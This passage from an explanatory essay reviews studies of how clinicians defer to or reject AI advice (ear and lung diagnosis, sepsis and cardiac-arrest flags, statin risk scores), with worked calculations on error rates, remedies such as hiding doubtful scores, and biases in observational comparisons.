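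Researchers can divide the number of overturned judgements by all readings, by the wrong suggestions only, or by the right judgements that met a wrong suggestion. The rate per reading is a product:

share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those cases the clinician had right alone × share of those right answers the clinician gives up

In the ear study, this is 14.3% × 41.4% × 54.0%, or 3.2%. The first factor depends on the software, and the second depends on how hard the cases are. The third is the closest to what most people mean by automation bias.

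A trial in lung pathology gives very different numbers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI system, at least four weeks apart. They planted no errors, and the system's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 81 of those 120, the pathologist had also been wrong without the system, so at most 39 involved a pathologist who had been right alone. In 12 readings, a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the wrong prediction.

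| Study | Per reading | Per wrong suggestion | Per right judgement that met a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | 3.2% (174 of 5,439) | 22% (174 of 777) | 54% (174 of 322) |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.2% (12 of 5,264) | 10% (12 of 120) | At least 31% (12 of at most 39) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% (38 of 560) | Above 7% | Above 7% |

The rate per reading is 14 times as high in the ear study as in the lung study, mostly because the advice was wrong six times as often. The rates in the last column could be much closer. To predict its own errors, a hospital therefore needs to know how often its own software is wrong, and can't use a rate per reading from a published experiment.

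### Mistakes the advice did not cause

Guo and colleagues also report a rate of 77.5%, counting the 93 of 120 readings in which the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. This rate does not measure deference alone, because it includes the 81 readings in which the pathologist had been wrong without help. Real AI errors tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, so many of these matches are probably shared mistakes.

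Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, designed their study to measure this overlap. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, using cases chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctor could see them in only 140.

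The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. Seeing the advice therefore explains only about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and possibly none, since the confidence interval runs from −3 to 37.

When the assistant was right, doctors agreed with its suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) if it was hidden, a difference of 18 points. On these figures, wrong advice swayed doctors about as much as right advice. They still did better overall with the assistant because it was right more often than not. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in about 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of the others. The sample is small, and the paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

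Clinicians also sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI agrees with it. In another study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI had agreed with the original diagnosis in 33 of these cases. Counting all 46 as automation bias, instead of only the other 13, would have more than tripled the rate.

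Hedman and colleagues' participants likewise changed 284 of 3,132 right answers (9%) to wrong ones when the AI agreed with them. That figure may be too high, because the underlying counts imply 78% accuracy with right advice, while the paper reports 83% elsewhere. The study had no group that read every photograph twice without advice, which would have shown directly how often participants change right answers on a second reading alone.

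### When results contradict the software

In the studies so far, clinicians could check the advice against an image or a patient's answers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would instead learn that the software was wrong from the results of treatment. The task is closer to deciding about a preventive drug, because the software sorts patients by how much they stand to gain.

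Doctors recruited online took part in two experiments, and the analysis covered the 223 who passed attention checks. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

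In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors gave it to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of those with the unfavourable one. Each doctor therefore treated about ten fewer patients in the unfavourable group, which meant about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, or about 35 of each doctor's 60 patients. False labelling therefore led to under-treatment when the drug worked and added to over-treatment when it didn't.

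At the end, the doctors rated the drug from 0 to 100. The useless drug should have scored 0, but they gave it 68 for patients with the favourable label and 47 for the others. One likely reason is that doctors who treated most patients had few untreated ones to compare them with. A typical doctor in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 patients with the favourable label, saw most of them recover, and left only six or seven untreated.

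Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been sensible here, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. This excuse is fair for the first few patients but weaker after 60. Doctors who prescribe statins get far less feedback than these doctors did, because they never see the heart attacks that statins prevent, and the ones statins fail to prevent may be years away.

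### Does the source of the advice matter?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, a doctor who follows a planted error from ChatGPT might have followed the same error from a colleague, so calling the result automation bias wrongly attributes an ordinary human weakness to the automation.

Qazi and colleagues' trial can't show whether wrong advice does more harm when it comes from an AI, because both groups could consult AI advice and differed only in whether it contained errors. Testing this would require another group that receives the same wrong advice, word for word, from a human expert. If both groups given wrong advice lose the same amount of accuracy, the harm comes from the misinformation, and any extra loss in the AI group is due to the source. Researchers would also need a group with no advice, to show how many doctors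 go wrong unaided. The Madrid study provided that comparison by hiding suggestions, but it had no human adviser.

There is some indirect evidence on each side. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version of their experiment, which didn't attribute the labels to AI. This fits the objection, though the earlier version also had different participants, who were members of the public.

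Researchers measure how far people move towards advice using the weight of advice, which is the change in someone's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice and 100% means adopting it. People typically move about 30% of the way, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' own study averaged 51% on a similar measure with AI advice, and an earlier study of GPs who estimated cancer risk with an AI found about 54%. These figures suggest that people give more weight to advice from computers, but they come from different people doing different tasks. Moving halfway is also roughly what a rational person would do with independent advice as good as their own judgement.

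Moving only partway toward a calculator's estimate can change a doctor's treatment decision. If she would put a patient's ten-year risk at 4% and PREVENT gives 8%, moving halfway brings her to 6%, above the 5% at which the American guideline firmly recommends a statin.

Whether bad advice came from a computer or a colleague makes no difference to a patient who gets a needless prescription, but it does affect the remedy. If doctors give computers too much authority, explanations, nudges or withholding the advice until the doctor has decided might help. If doctors are simply poor at spotting plausible errors, reducing the number of errors is more likely to help.

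### Experience, time pressure and difficulty

Experience seems to help, but less than some researchers claim. Hedman and colleagues write that their most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on the ratio of right answers lost to right answers kept when the advice was wrong, which was 0.9 for this group, below their cut-off of 1. But a ratio of 0.9 means that these doctors lost 47% of their right answers. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell 20 points, from 56% to 36%, while the medical students' fell 18 points, from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors remained more accurate than the students mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

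Other results suggest that more experienced clinicians rely modestly less on advice. In the other study of ear images, professors accepted 66% of AI recommendations that conflicted with their own diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience.

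Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving participants a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants abandoned 19 correct judgements after wrong advice with the countdown and 19 without it. The estimates that replaced them were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and participants relied on the AI slightly more under time pressure. With only 38 abandoned judgements, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how often this happened. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a busy clinic, which comes from the patients still waiting.

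The most striking figures on case difficulty come from Madrid, where the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis in the top three by 44 percentage points among the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 among the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked cases by how often unassisted doctors failed on them. A case that those doctors got wrong by bad luck counts as hard, which makes the assistant look more helpful on it than it was. A case they got right by good luck counts as easy, which makes the assistant look less helpful. Still, the pattern is plausible, since a doctor who would have been right anyway has little to gain from advice and could be misled by it.

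### Does frequent error make clinicians more sceptical?

If clinicians adjust to the quality of the advice, they should accept less of it when it is often wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors from an online panel. They gave each person 21 invented cases, each with a recommendation, and made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points.

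Even so, they accepted exactly half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They did notice some difference between right and wrong recommendations, because they accepted far more of the right ones and rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. Overall trust fell only slightly as the cases went on, and in one of the two sets it didn't fall at all.

Across studies, agreement with wrong advice declines as wrong advice becomes more common. Agreement was 78% in the lung trial, where 2% of predictions were wrong; 57% in Madrid, where 36% of visible suggestions were wrong; and 50% in this study, where 52% were wrong. But these studies differ in nearly everything else, and the lung and Madrid figures include shared mistakes. A proper test of whether the error rate causes the decline would randomly assign clinicians to software with different error rates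 on the same cases. The answer matters for statins because clinicians might give the least scrutiny to the rare errors of a very accurate flag.

### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians also often make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16%). The true rate could be as low as 10%, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. In Madrid, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from a correct, visible suggestion in 16 of 89 consultations (18%).

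In the lung trial, this was by far the larger problem. The pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong in about 370 of the 5,144 readings where the AI's prediction was right. Only 94 wrong diagnoses followed a wrong prediction. Pathologists were right in about 92% of readings with the AI and 83% without it, but the AI alone was right in 98% of these readings.

Clinicians who had been wrong alone often stayed wrong. Hedman and colleagues counted 746 such cases among 1,530 readings with right advice (49%), though allowing for the inconsistency in those counts lowers the share to about a third. In the other study of ear images, clinicians rejected 104 recommendations that conflicted with their own diagnosis, and their final answer was wrong in 71 of those cases. Junior residents were right in eight of their 48 rejections, and professors in 11 of 26.

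Choudhury and colleagues' rates can replace the invented ones in the example with 700 right flags, 300 wrong flags and 200 missed patients. A reviewer who accepts 50% of wrong flags and 84% of right ones, and finds none of the missed patients, leaves 150 people over-treated and about 315 under-treated, compared with 300 and 200 if she accepted every flag. Her review does more good than harm only if a missed treatment is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless one, or about 2.2 times if all the missing answers belonged to right recommendations. The careful reviewer accepted the same share of wrong flags, but her threshold was three times because she turned away fewer patients who needed treatment and found some of those the software had missed.

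This is only an illustration, since most of the participants were nurses judging written diagnoses. But it shows why we can't tell whether clinicians' review is worth having from a study that reports only how often they follow wrong advice.

### What written cases and archived images leave out

A doctor who doubts a risk flag can repeat the blood pressure, ask about smoking, order a scan or wait a week. These are the main ways of catching a wrong flag, and their absence from most of these experiments probably makes review look worse than it is. But participants also had the relevant facts in front of them and usually only one task to do, which would make review look better than it is, since a doctor in a clinic may see the flag among many others while the patient is talking. The experiments alone don't show which effect is larger.

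The stakes are also different, because misjudging a photograph harms no patient and gets nobody sued. Some participants may take less care as a result, while others may be unusually alert because they know someone is checking their answers.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A planted error may contradict something else on the page, whereas software that overestimates risk for a whole group of patients produces numbers that look normal. Researchers also choose how plausible to make the planted error, and that choice could affect the results as much as any characteristic of the clinicians.

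Counting how often clinicians accept advice can also miss ways the advice is useful. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI helps clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested statin but order an overdue cholesterol test because the flag made her look at the record.

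These experiments provide little evidence about omission errors. Nearly every case came with a suggestion, so participants had little chance to overlook patients because the software had not flagged them. The earlier experiment on electronic prescribing did test this. A similar test for statins would have to include unflagged patients who need treatment, and give the doctors enough other work that they might not look for them.

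## Experiments that changed how advice is shown and checked

Clinicians in those experiments followed much of the wrong advice, and researchers have tried to reduce this by changing the display or the order of work. Making clinicians more sceptical is not enough, because they would also reject more right advice. In the earlier example with 700 right flags and 300 wrong ones, if a warning lowered the careful reviewer's acceptance of both by ten percentage points, 30 fewer patients would be over-treated and 70 more would be under-treated. A study of any remedy therefore needs to measure how often clinicians follow right advice as well as wrong advice.

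*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Most measured how well clinicians performed with an AI system, but only two measured how often clinicians agreed with it when it was wrong. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinics or hospitals.

### Explaining the advice

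A doctor who can see why the software reached its answer might notice if the reason is wrong. For example, a statin flag could list how much each input added to the patient's risk, and the doctor might then see that the software had counted him as a smoker when he has never smoked. The list would not reveal a fault in the risk equation.

In a 2023 trial of AI explanations, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' performance. Jackson and colleagues list the trial among those in which explanations had no effect.

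Other studies don't give a clear reason to doubt that result. Of the 13 studies in the review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

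The results may be mixed partly because explanations make all advice more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. In three of the studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, yet two of those three were among the five that found an overall improvement. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 88% and of wrong advice from 50% to 70%. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, clinicians accept about seven more right answers and two more wrong ones, so the explanation looks helpful. If the AI is right in only 60, they accept about five more right answers and eight more wrong ones.

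In two studies in the review, clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation of wrong advice, which is the intended effect of an explanation in that case. But these studies measured trust by questionnaire, and a clinician can report less trust and still follow the advice.

### Confidence, accuracy and similar patients

A nudge is a small change to the display that leaves the clinician free to choose, such as stating the model's usual accuracy or colouring each suggestion by the model's confidence in it. Showing confidence should help if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong, but it could make clinicians more likely to accept a mistake made with high confidence. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

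Colour-coding a statin flag would also be confusing, because the risk is already a probability. A risk of 13.6% is high enough for treatment, but the figure doesn't show how reliable the estimate is. A doctor might easily read a red "13.6%" as a confident prediction.

One study in the review found that clinicians agreed more often with instructions than with neutral information, so they would probably accept "start a statin" more often than "ten-year risk 13.6%". Neutral wording might therefore prevent some commission errors, but I expect it would also reduce acceptance of correct flags.

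Stating a model's overall accuracy appears to do little good. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 people. Overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Information about how the AI had performed on similar past cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The abstract does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the result may not apply to doctors. It also reports that decisions improved overall but does not give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

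The result is plausible because overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in a subgroup. If software is right for 90% of all patients but only 60% of those with kidney disease, a doctor shown only the 90% figure would be more likely to accept a flag she ought to check in a patient with kidney disease. For a statin score, the equivalent would be its calibration among similar patients. A doctor might see that the software had predicted a risk of about 13% for men like her patient, and that 8% of them later had a heart attack or stroke. This is one of the few displays that could have revealed the old American score's overestimates.

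The drawback is that a hospital needs many similar patients with years of follow-up. Among 50 patients with a true risk of 10%, chance could easily produce anything from one event to nine, or 2% to 18%. With 500 patients, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%, but a group that large will include people who are less like the current patient.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Software could instead hide the advice most likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination. For each case, an AI model scored how likely each condition was, and the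 clinician decided whether to give any of the standard treatments: antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. They used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, and about 90% of the hidden scores were wrong. The table shows the results for those 28.

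| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores removed the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. A clinician who never sees a false "likely" for pneumonia has no new reason to give antibiotics. Hiding a false "unlikely" should likewise have returned missed treatment to 31%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may treat only the heart failure.

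Hiding the wrong scores was still better than showing them. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, hiding them would prevent about 14 needless treatments and add one missed treatment. The 11 extra missed treatments appear only in comparison with clinicians who had no AI.

Even that comparison has weaknesses. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the later errors. The researchers had also prespecified diagnosis, not treatment, as the outcome. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely when they hid the scores (63% without AI, 53% with wrong scores and 62% with hidden ones), and the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant.

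Hiding some scores did not stop clinicians from using correct advice. On the other 107 scores, which were always visible and 91% correct, accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with some hidden. Weighted by the number of scores, overall accuracy was roughly 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every score visible and 77% with some hidden. The model alone was correct about 74% of the time. Clinicians with some scores hidden therefore did better than either clinicians or the model alone, but researchers who knew the answers had chosen which scores to hide.

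Real software doesn't have the correct answers, so it would have to hide low-confidence scores instead. That would leave high-confidence errors on the screen and remove more correct advice. Statin software already withholds scores unintentionally when a patient has no recent cholesterol test. If doctors assume a missing score means low risk, some of those patients will go untreated. A message requesting the test would be safer than a blank.

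### Who goes first

A clinician who writes down her own judgement before seeing the software's advice can compare the two, and she may be less likely to adopt the software's answer automatically. But she may also become attached to her first answer and reject good advice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. The 27 doctors in the first group started with the AI's analysis. The 43 in the second group answered using ordinary sources such as Google and medical references, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. The system also produced a table that combined the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses, marked where they agreed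 and disagreed, and criticised each one.

Doctors scored an average of 75% before seeing the AI's advice, 82% when they saw it as a second opinion and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and its results also favoured showing the advice first.

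The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so these results don't show that answering before seeing the advice makes doctors better at rejecting it when it is wrong. The nearest evidence is that when doctors who answered first then consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of these rises and falls may have come from looking at the case again, since no group revised its answers without the AI.

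Answering first also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

The order in which the doctor and the AI answered also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The doctor's answers evidently influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to disregard them. This makes the AI's opinion a poor check on the doctor's, and its agreement may make her more confident in a mistake. Developers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's. A fixed equation such as PREVENT doesn't have this problem, because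 its result doesn't depend on what the doctor thinks.

Statin flags make it hard for the doctor to judge a patient before learning the software's view. If she assesses only flagged patients, she already knows that the software puts them above the threshold, even if it hides the number. To form an independent view, she would have to assess a mixture of flagged and unflagged patients, which would also let her find some of the patients the software had missed. But this would take far more time, and flags are largely meant to save that time. The doctor can more easily go first when a language model checks a plan she has already written.

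### When the software is better than its reviewer

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups of doctors who used it, though the differences were not statistically significant. The gap was 16 points in the 2024 GPT-4 trial that Sánchez cites, which used the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to their customised system. Their doctors' greater familiarity with the technology may also explain part of the change, since 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

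Newer systems outperform unaided doctors by a wider margin. In an April 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians at diagnosing emergency patients. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early cases. The model worked from text alone, while doctors also use images, sounds and a patient's manner (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026).

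Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses before settling on one. The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same project, describes the simulation. The doctor or AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for.

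Park Jeong-min (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. General physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and 22% when they couldn't. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that general physicians are a weak comparison because specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases. This objection is fair for the 36% figure but weaker for the emergency cases.

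The study compared the AI with doctors working without it, so it doesn't show what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answers. A rough calculation suggests that review could make them worse. Suppose a doctor rejects 16% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as participants, mostly nurses, did in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, and that when she rejects a wrong answer, her own diagnosis is right 36% of the time. Out of 100 hard cases, she would replace about 13 of the AI's 83 right answers with wrong ones and correct about three of its 17 wrong answers. Accuracy would fall from 83% to about 73%, still twice her accuracy alone. To avoid lowering it, she would have to reject fewer than about 4% of the right answers. She would probably correct even fewer wrong answers than this calculation assumes, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for her too.

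Reviewing flags leaves more room for error than reviewing diagnoses, because a doctor corrects a wrong flag by rejecting it and doesn't need to find another diagnosis. With the same 83 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and counting every error equally, she could reject up to about 10% of right flags before her review did more harm than good. That is still below the 16% in the experiment.

These figures are a reason to be wary of overrides based only on a doctor's general impression, at least where the software has proved more accurate than she is. Her review can still help because she may know things that weren't entered into the model, such as that the patient stopped taking his tablets or that his blood pressure was high because he had run up the stairs. Deciding on a statin, unlike solving a diagnostic puzzle, also depends on the patient's preferences. Hospitals may also want a doctor to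 sign so that someone is responsible for the decision, whether or not her review improves accuracy.

Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To measure the value of doctors' review, such a study would need to compare the AI's answers before and after doctors changed them, and record which changes were right.

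## What records and incidents from systems in use show

Most record systems log each flag and what the clinician did about it, so hospitals can study real decisions without running an experiment. But the logs rarely include the right decision, and readers have to interpret the clinicians' responses.

### How often clinicians respond to flags

Clinicians' response rates vary widely. They overrode about 60% of the kidney-disease flags and more than 90% of some drug warnings. Responses to sepsis flags also vary widely. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, so hospitals use software to spot it early. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of flags from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. At five hospitals using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System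 (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 flags. They entered 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*).

Acknowledging a flag is presumably less work than evaluating one, so the difference is probably real. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design TREWS, but it also lists differences in training data, the definition of sepsis and hospital support. At clinicians' request, the developers set TREWS to raise a flag only after a sign of organ damage. This makes the flag more believable, but it also delays it, which makes the warning less useful.

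None of these rates measures how good the review was. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS flags they evaluated and dismissed the other 62%. If 40 of every 100 flags were right, a clinician who confirmed 38 of those 40 and none of the wrong ones would have an override rate of 62%. A clinician who confirmed 38 of the 100 flags at random would have the same rate, but would confirm about 15 right flags and 23 wrong ones, and dismiss about 25 patients who had sepsis.

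A rising override rate is also hard to interpret. In the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would override 300 of 1,000 flags (30%) before the hospital lowered its threshold and 500 of 1,300 (38%) afterwards. A manager might blame alert fatigue for the increase, even though the reviewer is as attentive as before.

To show alert fatigue, researchers have to find that clinicians handle the same kind of flag worse when they get more of them. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) published figures on TREWS that allow a partial test, in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*. They counted the flags on each patient's unit in the previous three hours, relative to the number of admissions. The average was 0.32 for flags that clinicians confirmed within three hours and 0.30 for the others, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from fatigue. These patients all had sepsis,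 so the figures can't show whether busy clinicians become careless with wrong flags. TREWS also raised only about one flag for every 15 patient visits it screened, which may be too few to cause fatigue.

Time on shift may matter more than the number of flags. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several language models. The researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency department units, only one of which had the system. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (confidence interval 17% to 38%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At that rate, if 68% of doctors used the system at the start of a shift, about 29% would use it five hours later.

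Yesil also reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks of the study, and attributes this to fatigue during shifts. But fatigue that builds up within each shift can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks. Doctors may also have lost interest in a new tool, or learned when it was worth opening. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests some deliberate choice. Poor advice is an unlikely reason, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate.

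Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but that difference could be due to chance. In July, the developers of what appears to be the same system had said that it shortened admission by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes (Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026)). The developers and the study may have measured different stages of a visit, but the study's figures are more reliable because it had a comparison unit. Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, so the results may not apply to flags that interrupt doctors.

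### Flags acted on and flags ignored

A more ambitious use of records is to compare patients whose flags led to action with patients whose flags didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at a South Korean hospital for all of 2023. The software calculated a score from 0 to 100 from pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, all routinely measured, and raised a flag at 95. It flagged 2,906 of 35,627 admissions to general wards. Staff reassessed the patient or added treatment within 24 hours in 1,409 of the flagged admissions (48%) and did neither in the other 1,497.

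| | Action within 24 hours | No action |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged admissions | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| Deaths in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |

If acting on the flags caused the whole difference in cardiac arrests, staff would prevent about one arrest for every 100 flags they acted on. After adjustment for age, sex, department, season, weekday and condition on admission, the risk of an arrest was 46% lower when staff acted on a flag (confidence interval 12% to 80%).

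But nobody assigned the patients to these groups. The hospital's emergency response team worked from 7am to 6pm on weekdays, and many of the patients in the no-action group were admitted outside those hours. Fewer staff are around at night to notice any problem, whether or not software has flagged it. The no-action patients were also two years older on average and sicker on admission, but the action group was sicker when the flag appeared. Single vital signs had crossed a conventional alarm limit in 52% of the action group, compared with 40% of the no-action group. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, and Park and colleagues had no data on patients' other illnesses, which might have helped show which mattered more.

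Park and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. A factor that made both action and survival without an arrest about three times as likely could account for the whole estimate. One that made both about 1.5 times as likely could make the confidence interval include no benefit. They regard the result as robust, but low staffing at night could plausibly have a 1.5-fold effect.

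The timing of the response causes another problem, which adjustment for patients' characteristics doesn't fix. A patient who has a cardiac arrest an hour after the flag, before anyone has reassessed him, would presumably count as a no-action patient, even if a nurse was on her way. Here is how that could create a difference if the response did no good at all:

1. The software flags 2,000 patients, of whom 40 will have an arrest. Staff intend to act on half of the patients, chosen at random, so 20 of the 40 are in each half.
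2. Ten of the 40 arrests, five in each half, happen before staff can respond.
3. The five early arrests among patients due for a response count as no action, because no action took place.
4. The action group now has 15 arrests among 995 patients (1.5%), and the no-action group has 25 among 1,005 (2.5%).

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients can join the action group only if they get through the first few hours. A small amount of this bias could explain the Korean result. If seven of the 31 arrests in the no-action group happened to patients whom staff were about to reassess, moving those patients to the action group would make the arrest rate 1.6% in both groups.

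Park and colleagues also found that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four. This is weaker evidence for a fast response than it appears, because the deterioration may have caused the late response. For example, staff may respond to a patient 22 hours after a flag because he has suddenly got worse. People affiliated with VUNO, which makes the software, co-wrote the study. A randomised trial of the software is under way.

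### The dispute over TREWS

Two groups of researchers argued over a similar comparison in 2022. The TREWS developers had studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software flagged before they received antibiotics. The 4,220 patients whose flags clinicians confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the other 2,657, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected that a doctor who already suspects sepsis will be quick to confirm the flag and treat the patient. An invented example shows how this could make a useless flag look effective. Suppose the software flags 1,000 patients with sepsis, and doctors already suspect it in 600 of them. Because those 600 get early treatment, 10% of them die, compared with 20% of the other 400. Doctors promptly confirm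 80% of the flags for the 600 and 30% for the 400.

| | Promptly confirmed | Not promptly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Already suspected | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 12 deaths |
| Not suspected | 120 patients, 24 deaths | 280 patients, 56 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 72 deaths (12%) | 400 patients, 68 deaths (17%) |

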